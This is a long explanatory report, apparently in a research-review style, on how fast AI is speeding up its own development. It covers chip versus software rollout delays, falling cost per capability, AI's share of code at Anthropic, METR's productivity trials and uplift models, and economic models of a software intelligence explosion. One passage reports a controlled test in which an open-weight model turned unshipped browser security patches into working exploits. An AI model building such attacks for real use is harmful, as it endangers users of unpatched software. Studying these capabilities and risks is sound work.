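which gives 75% for the last 18 months and 60% for the last 12. The second figure fits a separate measurement. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts growth in total computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year, and in that case 62% of the total was less than a year old.

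The next table compares two improvements that each double the work a chip can do. We assume that capacity starts at 1 and would double every nine months without either improvement, and that the new chip takes over all sales on the first day.

| Months after the improvement becomes available | Neither improvement | Software twice as efficient | New chip twice as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
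| 9 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 18 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 27 | 8 | 16 | 15 |

After nine months the new chip has raised capacity by 50%, half of what the software achieved immediately. After 27 months the two gains are nearly equal. Once a chip is in volume production, the remaining delay is a matter of months. Most of the hardware delay comes earlier, between tape-out and first use. Rubin and Jalapeño took 10 to 13 months to get through that stage, and adding the nine months gives 19 to 22 months from tape-out to half the full effect.

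A new chip doesn't take over all sales on its first day, so 19 to 22 months is optimistic. Nvidia's H100 launched in late 2022 and its sales grew enormously during 2023, according to Epoch AI. The next generation, Blackwell, reached large volume in early to mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Blackwell has since largely displaced the H100 and its close relative the H200. A newcomer's chip could take much longer, or never dominate. The calculation also counts all chips sold, including some still waiting for a building or a power supply.

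New chips matter more for AI agents than their raw speed suggests, because running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, and both have improved. Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide 78% of the capacity to run agents.

The software column's "all installed chips at once" is also optimistic. It is realistic for one company's own chips but much less so for the world's, because a developer can change the software only on chips it controls. Epoch AI concludes that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to leading-edge AI. Other companies must wait for the developer to publish its method, or find it themselves. Even then, some improvements don't transfer, since a kernel written for one type of chip may be useless on another.

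### How fast the cost of an ability is falling

Software and hardware improvements both lower the price of getting an AI system to do a given task. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

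Roodman and Bye's most striking example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for four hundredths of a cent, a 725-fold drop. That is far faster than average, which fits their finding that the cost of a new ability falls about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for something new, until competitors catch up.

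Better chips explain only part of the fall in cost. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given AI score falls six times faster than the cost of computing. A given score becomes about 13 times cheaper in a year, while computing takes about six years to fall that much, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. The rest of the fall must come from software, competition and pricing. A company that sells at a loss will make progress look faster than it is.

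In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the contribution of software. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token, then estimated how quickly the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and late 2025. For the models that offered the best value, it fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Next they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them because many companies compete to host them. Finally, they divided by the fall in hardware prices.

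The remaining software gain was about 3-fold a year. Everything else therefore contributed about 1.7-fold if the total fall in cost was 5-fold, or about 3.3-fold if it was 10-fold. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for between half and two thirds of the fall. This is the best available split, but it is imprecise. Gundlach and colleagues had so little data on SWE-bench Verified, their test of software engineering, that their results are consistent with no progress at all. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

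A 3-fold software gain is about as large as the 2.6-fold yearly growth in total computing capacity. Together they would let the world run nearly eight times as much AI of a fixed ability each year as the year before. Since the two contributions are similar in size for now, the case for worrying about software first has to rest on its shorter delays and the chance that software progress will accelerate. The 3-fold figure covers all software progress, whether people or AI designed it, and nobody has published a figure for the part that AI designed.

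The savings from falling prices have gone into greater ability, so the leading models are still not cheap to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole test on new models stayed level or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer.

### What slows software down

Training is the largest fixed delay in improving AI, and developers have some ways to reduce it. They can keep post-training an existing model, or find methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that training efficiency doubles about every four and a half months. At that rate, a result that takes a three-month run today would take six weeks on the same chips in four and a half months. Developers who want a better model than today's may still train for the full three months, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far continued post-training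 or more efficient training can go.

Testing takes longer when it's hard to say what a correct result looks like. AlphaEvolve's kernel had to produce the same answers in less time, and a computer can check that. No such check can establish how a newly trained model will behave in situations nobody has tried. So the developer has to decide how many weeks of testing are enough, and a developer that feels rushed can stop sooner.

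Customers who don't update cause another kind of delay, and it makes them less safe because attackers can study a repair to learn how to attack software that doesn't have it yet. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an AI model that anyone can download. The model studied security repairs that hadn't yet reached the Firefox browser's more than 200 million users, and used them to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

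If the cost of such attacks fell 13-fold a year, the same attack would cost about $77 a year later. This is only an illustration, since Roodman and Bye measured mathematics, science and games, not attacks. Still, it suggests that an update schedule that was safe when attacks needed an expert may not stay safe for long.

AI models that run on the developer's own servers largely avoid this problem. The developer replaces the model, and customers get the new version the next time they use the service. Some businesses ask to stay on an older version so that their products don't change unexpectedly, but the developer can eventually withdraw the old version.

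Safety certification can make a software improvement take as long to come into use as a hardware one. Regulators want evidence that the software in an aircraft or a medical device is safe, and they may want new evidence when it changes. The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and cleared it to fly again 20 months later, in November 2020. Revised flight-control software was a central part of the repair. Jalapeño's planned time from tape-out to first use is shorter, at 13 months. Certification delays apply to ordinary programs in regulated industries, but an AI developer doesn't need a certificate to use a new model in its own research.

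## How much code does AI write, and how much faster is software being made?

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI writes more than 80% of the code that goes into use, and engineers merge about eight times as much code a day as they did in 2024. The useful work each person completes has grown much less. Two outside estimates, neither of them firm, are that Anthropic's researchers completed about 1.55 or 2.5 times as much useful work in the first half of 2026 as they would have without AI.

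The share of code that AI writes, the amount of code and the useful work completed matter to different parts of the case for putting software first. The share indicates how far AI has taken over programming. The amount matters for deployment risk, because any line that goes into use can contain a fault, useful or not. But only useful work can speed up AI research, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

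### The share of code that AI writes

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent.

Anthropic measures what share of the lines merged into production it can trace to Claude. A line counts as Claude's if Claude wrote it, even if an engineer worked out what the program should do.

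Anthropic considers its figure too low because its tracing system misses some of Claude's work and the lines not traced to Claude include files that ordinary programs generated. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Some arithmetic supports a higher share. If output per engineer is eight times the 2024 level and a fifth of it isn't traced to Claude, that fifth is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who have mostly stopped writing code by hand are unlikely to be writing 60% more than they did in 2024, so a large part of the untraced code probably isn't theirs.

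The share is far lower in public code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in June 2026 Claude Code made 4.5% of public commits on GitHub, or about 2.6 million a week. A commit is a saved set of changes, and GitHub is the site where most of the world's programmers keep their projects. In February, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, put Claude Code's share at about 4%.

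These percentages cover one company's product. Such counts usually rely on the co-author line that Claude Code adds to commits, which users can switch off. They also miss code copied from chatbots or written with rival tools. The share for all AI systems together must be higher than 4.5%, but we can't tell from labelled commits how much higher.

Building an AI model involves much more than writing code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a broader measure of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories.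 Claude examined how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then graded the level of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

By August, Claude was leading about 26% of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervised. That share was under 1% in February according to IT之家, and 1% in March according to Chan and colleagues. More than 90% of the work in August involved at least close collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

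That rise is steep, but a threshold can exaggerate it. If a large group of tasks were just below the "AI-led" level in the spring, a modest improvement in the models would have raised many of them to that level at once. Anthropic also used its own model for the grading.

Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI and Google on how widely their staff use AI, but neither statement gives the share of code that AI writes. OpenAI says AI assists work in practically all parts of the company, with agents helping to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, though how much varies by task.

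OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds up the time that coding agents spend running and converts it into eight-hour workdays. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. An agent's workday isn't equivalent to a person's, since an agent can spend hours on an approach that fails. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully, more than half still needed at least one human intervention.

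### The amount of code

The number of lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher's analysis of these figures, puts daily lines merged per engineer at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

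The figure is per person, so hiring doesn't explain the rise. A change in who counts as a contributor could explain some of it. Anthropic divides by the number of people who have merged any code in the past twelve months, so the average would go up if occasional contributors stopped merging code. Kwa thinks a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

The eightfold increase is also an average, so most engineers may be merging less than eight times as much code. At OpenAI, use of coding agents is very uneven. By mid-August, the median researcher there was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, while the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. If Anthropic's staff differ as much, a minority of heavy users could account for most of the growth.

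Code has also multiplied outside the AI companies. Anthropic notes that GitHub received about one billion commits in all of 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 weekly average. Some of the increase may reflect smaller commits, because an agent can save its work after every step, but GitHub's chief operating officer has said the company is pushing hard to keep up with demand.

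A rewrite of Bun shows how much code one person can now produce with AI. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July 2026, its creator Jarred Sumner described how Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days with one engineer supervising, a rate of nearly 50,000 lines of the original a day.

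GitHub's project was larger and slower. In November, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, an article in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reported that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. He put the AI bill at about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line, and estimated that the same job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

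Rewrites suit AI well because the old program defines what the new one should do, and an agent can run both versions and compare the results. They also show why lines of code are a poor measure of progress. A finished port adds hundreds of thousands of lines, yet the program does much the same job as before. The owner may still have good reasons to pay for the port, such as Rust's protection against common memory errors.

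### Passing tests and finishing work

Benchmarks were an early reason to think AI-written code would be useful. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and bug report, and the model solves the task if its fix passes the project's own tests. Anthropic reports that models' scores on it rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years.

A repair can pass those tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR researchers reported this in a March 2026 note, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and "main" is the project's main version. Chan and colleagues cite the note as evidence that success on benchmarks does not always make people more productive. Tests check what a program does, but maintainers also have to read the change, fit it in with the rest of the code and work on it for years.

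The note appeared in March, so it can't cover the models that came later in 2026. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. The company also tracks how often Claude Code completes a task without needing correction. For the most open-ended problems, this rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so these figures are more reliable for comparing months than as absolute success rates.

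### Trials of working speed

The best way to find out whether AI makes people faster is to decide at random when they may use it. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The developers listed 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The developers then recorded how long each task took.

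Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), according to METR's restatement of the result, but they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is dated, because it concerns the tools of early 2025 and developers who knew their own code extremely well. Their mistaken belief matters more today, because much of the later evidence consists of people's opinions about their own speed.

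METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Of its 57 developers, 10 had taken part in the first trial. These returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, which means they worked about 1.2 times as fast, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI made no difference.

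METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because people had begun to avoid working without AI. Some developers declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One compared working the old way to walking across a city when used to taking an Uber.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 80% on the other five. The overall saving would be 45%, but if the developer leaves the five tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving would be only 10%.

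The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the rules. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to the group without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

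METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials that give everyone the same fixed tasks. Amy Deng of METR has also examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from the organisation's technical staff to set an upper limit on the gain. The method gives only an upper limit because it compares the time each task took with the time it would have taken without AI, and staff would not have done some of those tasks without AI.

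### What people report about themselves

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Mythos Preview, a powerful model it had not released to the public. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the general claim plausible.

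Workers' estimates of how much AI helps them depend on the question. In a larger survey, conducted between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording.

The gap arises because people take on different work when AI makes some of it quicker. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of some data. Building it without AI would have taken much longer, but the researcher wouldn't have bothered, and the project would hardly have suffered. A more impressive case at Anthropic raises the same difficulty. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would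 have needed four years to do this. The fixes were valuable, but Anthropic had not been planning to spend four years of anyone's time on them, so they can't have been worth four years of work to the company.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's respondents later estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The two groups were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other. METR also examined the seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier mistakes, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

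The sample also has weaknesses. METR found many participants through its own contacts and GitHub, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Those who did may be unusually keen on AI or unusually sceptical of it.

METR has criticised Anthropic's surveys for similar reasons. It suspects that staff answer by imagining how long their current tasks would take without AI, which counts work they took on only because AI made it easy. Its strongest criticism is of an earlier and much smaller survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic had relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees to argue that its Opus 4.6 model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR accepted that conclusion on other evidence, but it objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one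 missing answer as a "no".

The worry here was the opposite of the one about the poll of 130. A company has a reason to report a low number if it wants to show that its model is safe, and a high number if it wants to show that its model is useful. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much AI has raised the value of employees' work. It expects their answers might be better grounded and less biased, because they are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI tools pays off.

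### From lines of code to useful work

Coding is only part of most technical jobs, so faster coding speeds up the whole job by less. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week on code and 20 on everything else, such as meetings, planning and reading results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, it takes 2.5 hours. The week's work now takes 22.5 hours instead of 40, and 40 divided by 22.5 is about 1.8. In general, if coding is a share p of the job and becomes s times faster,

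speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law limits this speedup, just as it limits how much faster design can shorten a chip schedule. If coding takes half of an engineer's time, even instant coding would only double the engineer's speed. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

The calculation assumes that the engineer does the same mix of work as before. Then the amount of code would also rise only 1.8-fold, because each project would still need as much planning and discussion. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code, so the mix must have changed, or the lines must have become less valuable. The dispute over uplift (how many times more useful work people complete with AI than without it) is mostly about how valuable the extra code is.

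Thomas Kwa tried to answer this with a standard model from economics. In its simplest form, output depends on code and on everything else, and each doubling of the code helps by the same proportion. If M is the increase in code and β is the share of time people spent on coding before AI, and other work stays the same,

uplift = M^β

With M at 8 and β at 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa asked colleagues to estimate β and used roughly the median. The choice matters a lot, since uplift would be 1.9 with β at 0.3 and 4.3 with β at 0.7.

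The simple version also assumes a fixed value for how easily code can replace other work. Code might replace some thinking, as when a researcher runs ten quick experiments instead of working out which one to run, or the experiments might be useless until somebody has thought hard about the results. Economists call this the "elasticity of substitution", which is high when one kind of work easily replaces another. Kwa calculated what else would have to be true at each elasticity for the amount of code to have risen exactly eightfold.

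| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up for each hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple version) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift is almost the same in each row. When code is a poor replacement for other work, the amount of code can rise eightfold only if coding has become extremely fast, and people then gain by spending the time they save on that other work. If code is a good replacement, people spend nearly all their time on it, so a smaller speed-up produces the same amount. The agreement is partly luck, because the formula is least sensitive to the elasticity when code has risen about 7.4-fold. Anthropic could test the model by publishing how its researchers now divide their time.

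Kwa also considered the case where AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, which lowered the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. Overall, he estimates that coding agents alone give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5. He says this is his personal opinion and that others at METR disagree.

AI may write more lines than a task needs, and this padding is the easiest doubt to quantify. In METR's first trial, ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use it. Kwa's rough central estimate is that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which would reduce the real increase from 8-fold to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to around 2. He doubts that padding explains much more, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the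 old level, and later models were not much wordier. Most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 times must therefore have another cause.

Apart from the problem of padding, some of the code people now write may barely matter. Kwa has seen colleagues build a tool to draw a diagram of a project's tasks, and redo an entire statistical analysis for one quick check. Such work can be sensible. If AI makes a tool 25 times quicker to build, it can be worth building even if it is only a twenty-fifth as valuable as important code that would take as long to write by hand. But the line count includes lines of minor and important code equally. People may also write more code than they should because they enjoy it, whereas the model assumes that they divide their time in the way that is best for their research.

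These discounts multiply. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.7-fold, and the square root of 2.7 gives an uplift of 1.6. Neither assumption is extreme, and together they remove most of the gain Kwa estimates.

That result is close to the guess in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI systems. The post responds to Anthropic's poll and puts the true gain at about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, with low confidence in both figures. It says Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some detail seem to put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x. Kwa's formula gives 1.55x only if the extra code is worth about as much as a 2.4-fold increase in the old kind of code.

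Redwood Research also complains that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "four times" meant. In the strongest sense, which Redwood calls serial labour acceleration, AI helps as much as making every employee four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. In a weaker sense, AI helps as much as having four times as many employees, which is a smaller gain because people get in each other's way and some work has to happen in order. In the weakest sense, last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, but this again counts tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic later described its method in more detail in the safety report for another model.

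The poll and the lower estimates could therefore be honest answers to different questions. The strong sense matters most for the speed of AI research, and the evidence for a fourfold gain in that sense is poor. A gain of 1.5 to 2.5 times fits the evidence better. Kwa's figure could still be too low, since it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, his simple model would give 3.2 instead of 2.8.

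AI progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because it depends on computing power for experiments as well as on people. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that the acceleration due to AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress. Kwa argues that this is consistent with researchers working more than twice as fast. He borrows a rough formula in which progress grows with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed when computing power stays the same, so researchers working 2.8 times as fast would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. By November, Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026), which cited METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

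## Is AI speeding up its own development, and could that continue without new chips?

Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and AI probably accounts for most of the increase. METR reached that conclusion after working inside the company for eleven weeks. Its finding is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI development, but the range of plausible figures is wide, and Anthropic kept most of the supporting evidence out of the published version.

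METR's result doesn't show that software could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's computing power was growing the whole time. That part of the case rests on economic models, whose results depend on how fast good ideas run out and how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Researchers have only rough estimates of both.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had access to about fifteen interviews and to internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team did not ask to try the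 unreleased models itself.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would hardly count as an acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

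Evidence from Anthropic's unreleased models makes it more likely that the change in pace is lasting. The public models alone could fit a single jump in progress, with Mythos Preview, and the old pace otherwise. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the newer internal models don't fit that pattern, and that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

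The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress are too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier figures are too low, 1.4 may be closer to the truth for Anthropic too.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer or an expert can grade. They said that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised them. It is uncertain how much faster the models are improving at open-ended work, and models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks.

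### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's reason was that the details could help other AI developers speed up, which is plausible because competitors could use a description of what made research faster.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

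METR also disclosed reasons for caution about its own position. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable.

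Anthropic also left details out of the public version of an earlier risk report, from August. In that version, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

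The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the company's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

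Most forecasts had been lower. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. That makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its result.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, but Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

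AI has helped mainly by making experiments faster to set up. Brinsa describes a researcher who said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now they try far more ideas. People still direct the work. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

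The 80% estimate allows a rough check against the evidence on researchers' speed. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the formula Kwa borrowed, progress grows with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed, so researchers would need to work about 2.7 times as fast to produce that gain. That is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for earlier in the year.

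Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reaches a much higher figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Her calculation has three steps.

1. Progress comes from both software and bigger training runs. If software supplied half to two thirds of the progress before, and training runs keep growing at their old pace, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
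2. Software progress itself needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in research labour must be the square of the gain in software progress, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. After several months it might have to be about 10 times.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treats those polls as very loose evidence, and people have often overestimated how much AI speeds them up. A lower figure fits the more careful estimates better. Cotra is also right that doubling progress requires much more than doubling research labour.

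A larger gain in labour would be a mixed sign for future progress. If researchers are getting ten times as much done but the models are improving only twice as fast, then extra labour doesn't speed up progress very much. On the other hand, AI's contribution to labour can keep growing quickly. Cotra considers it reasonable to expect researchers to speed up further as the models improve, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

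The public evidence from OpenAI is thinner. *Research acceleration*, its September 2026 account, reports 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's research organisation would have about four times the labour of its human staff alone. But the figure doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

### When progress speeds itself up

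A company can double its pace of progress once without that pace continuing to rise. If AI made researchers three times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would speed up, then gradually slow as good ideas became harder to find. Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI adds enough research labour to more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next one.

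Chan and colleagues express this with a standard model from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises over time, t.
- E is effective research labour, which includes people and AI systems.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling E makes progress 2^λ times as fast.
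- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the same labour produces a percentage growth rate that is 2^β times smaller.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = A^(−β) · E^λ

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Software can also improve by making training more efficient, which produces more capable researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this raises effective labour in the same proportion, and they admit the assumption is questionable. In either case E = kA, where k is a constant, and substituting this into the equation gives

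growth rate = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the growth rate then rises as A rises, and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. For the growth rate to stay steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means software quality doubles r times for each doubling of labour.

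Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software is currently making training more efficient. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

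The result is very different when r is below 1. The table compares their example with one case where r is 1 and another where β is still 1.01 but λ is 0.70.

| Doublings of software quality | Months taken, r = 1.39 | Months taken, r = 1 | Months taken, r = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 13.5 | 17 |
| 6 | 15 | 27 | 49 |
| 9 | 17 | 40.5 | 111 |

In the last column, nine doublings still make the software 512 times as good, but they take more than nine years, and by then progress has slowed to about a seventh of its original speed. A value of r below 1 therefore rules out a runaway process but allows large gains.

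The 17 months begin when AI takes over all AI research, which hasn't happened. Chan and colleagues say the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. Their example leaves out any sudden jump in research labour at the moment of full automation. Such a jump would make the early doublings quicker.

The model can't stay accurate for long. In the example, the doublings keep getting shorter, so software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. Solomonoff's 1985 model of faster chips produced the same impossible result. Progress is limited because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware can run only so fast. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

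### How well researchers know r

The main estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They studied the history of three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But the 90% intervals reported by Chan and colleagues are very wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies entirely above 1.

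Even the central estimates give very different timings. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 31 months when r is 1.2, but after about 9 months when r is 1.9.

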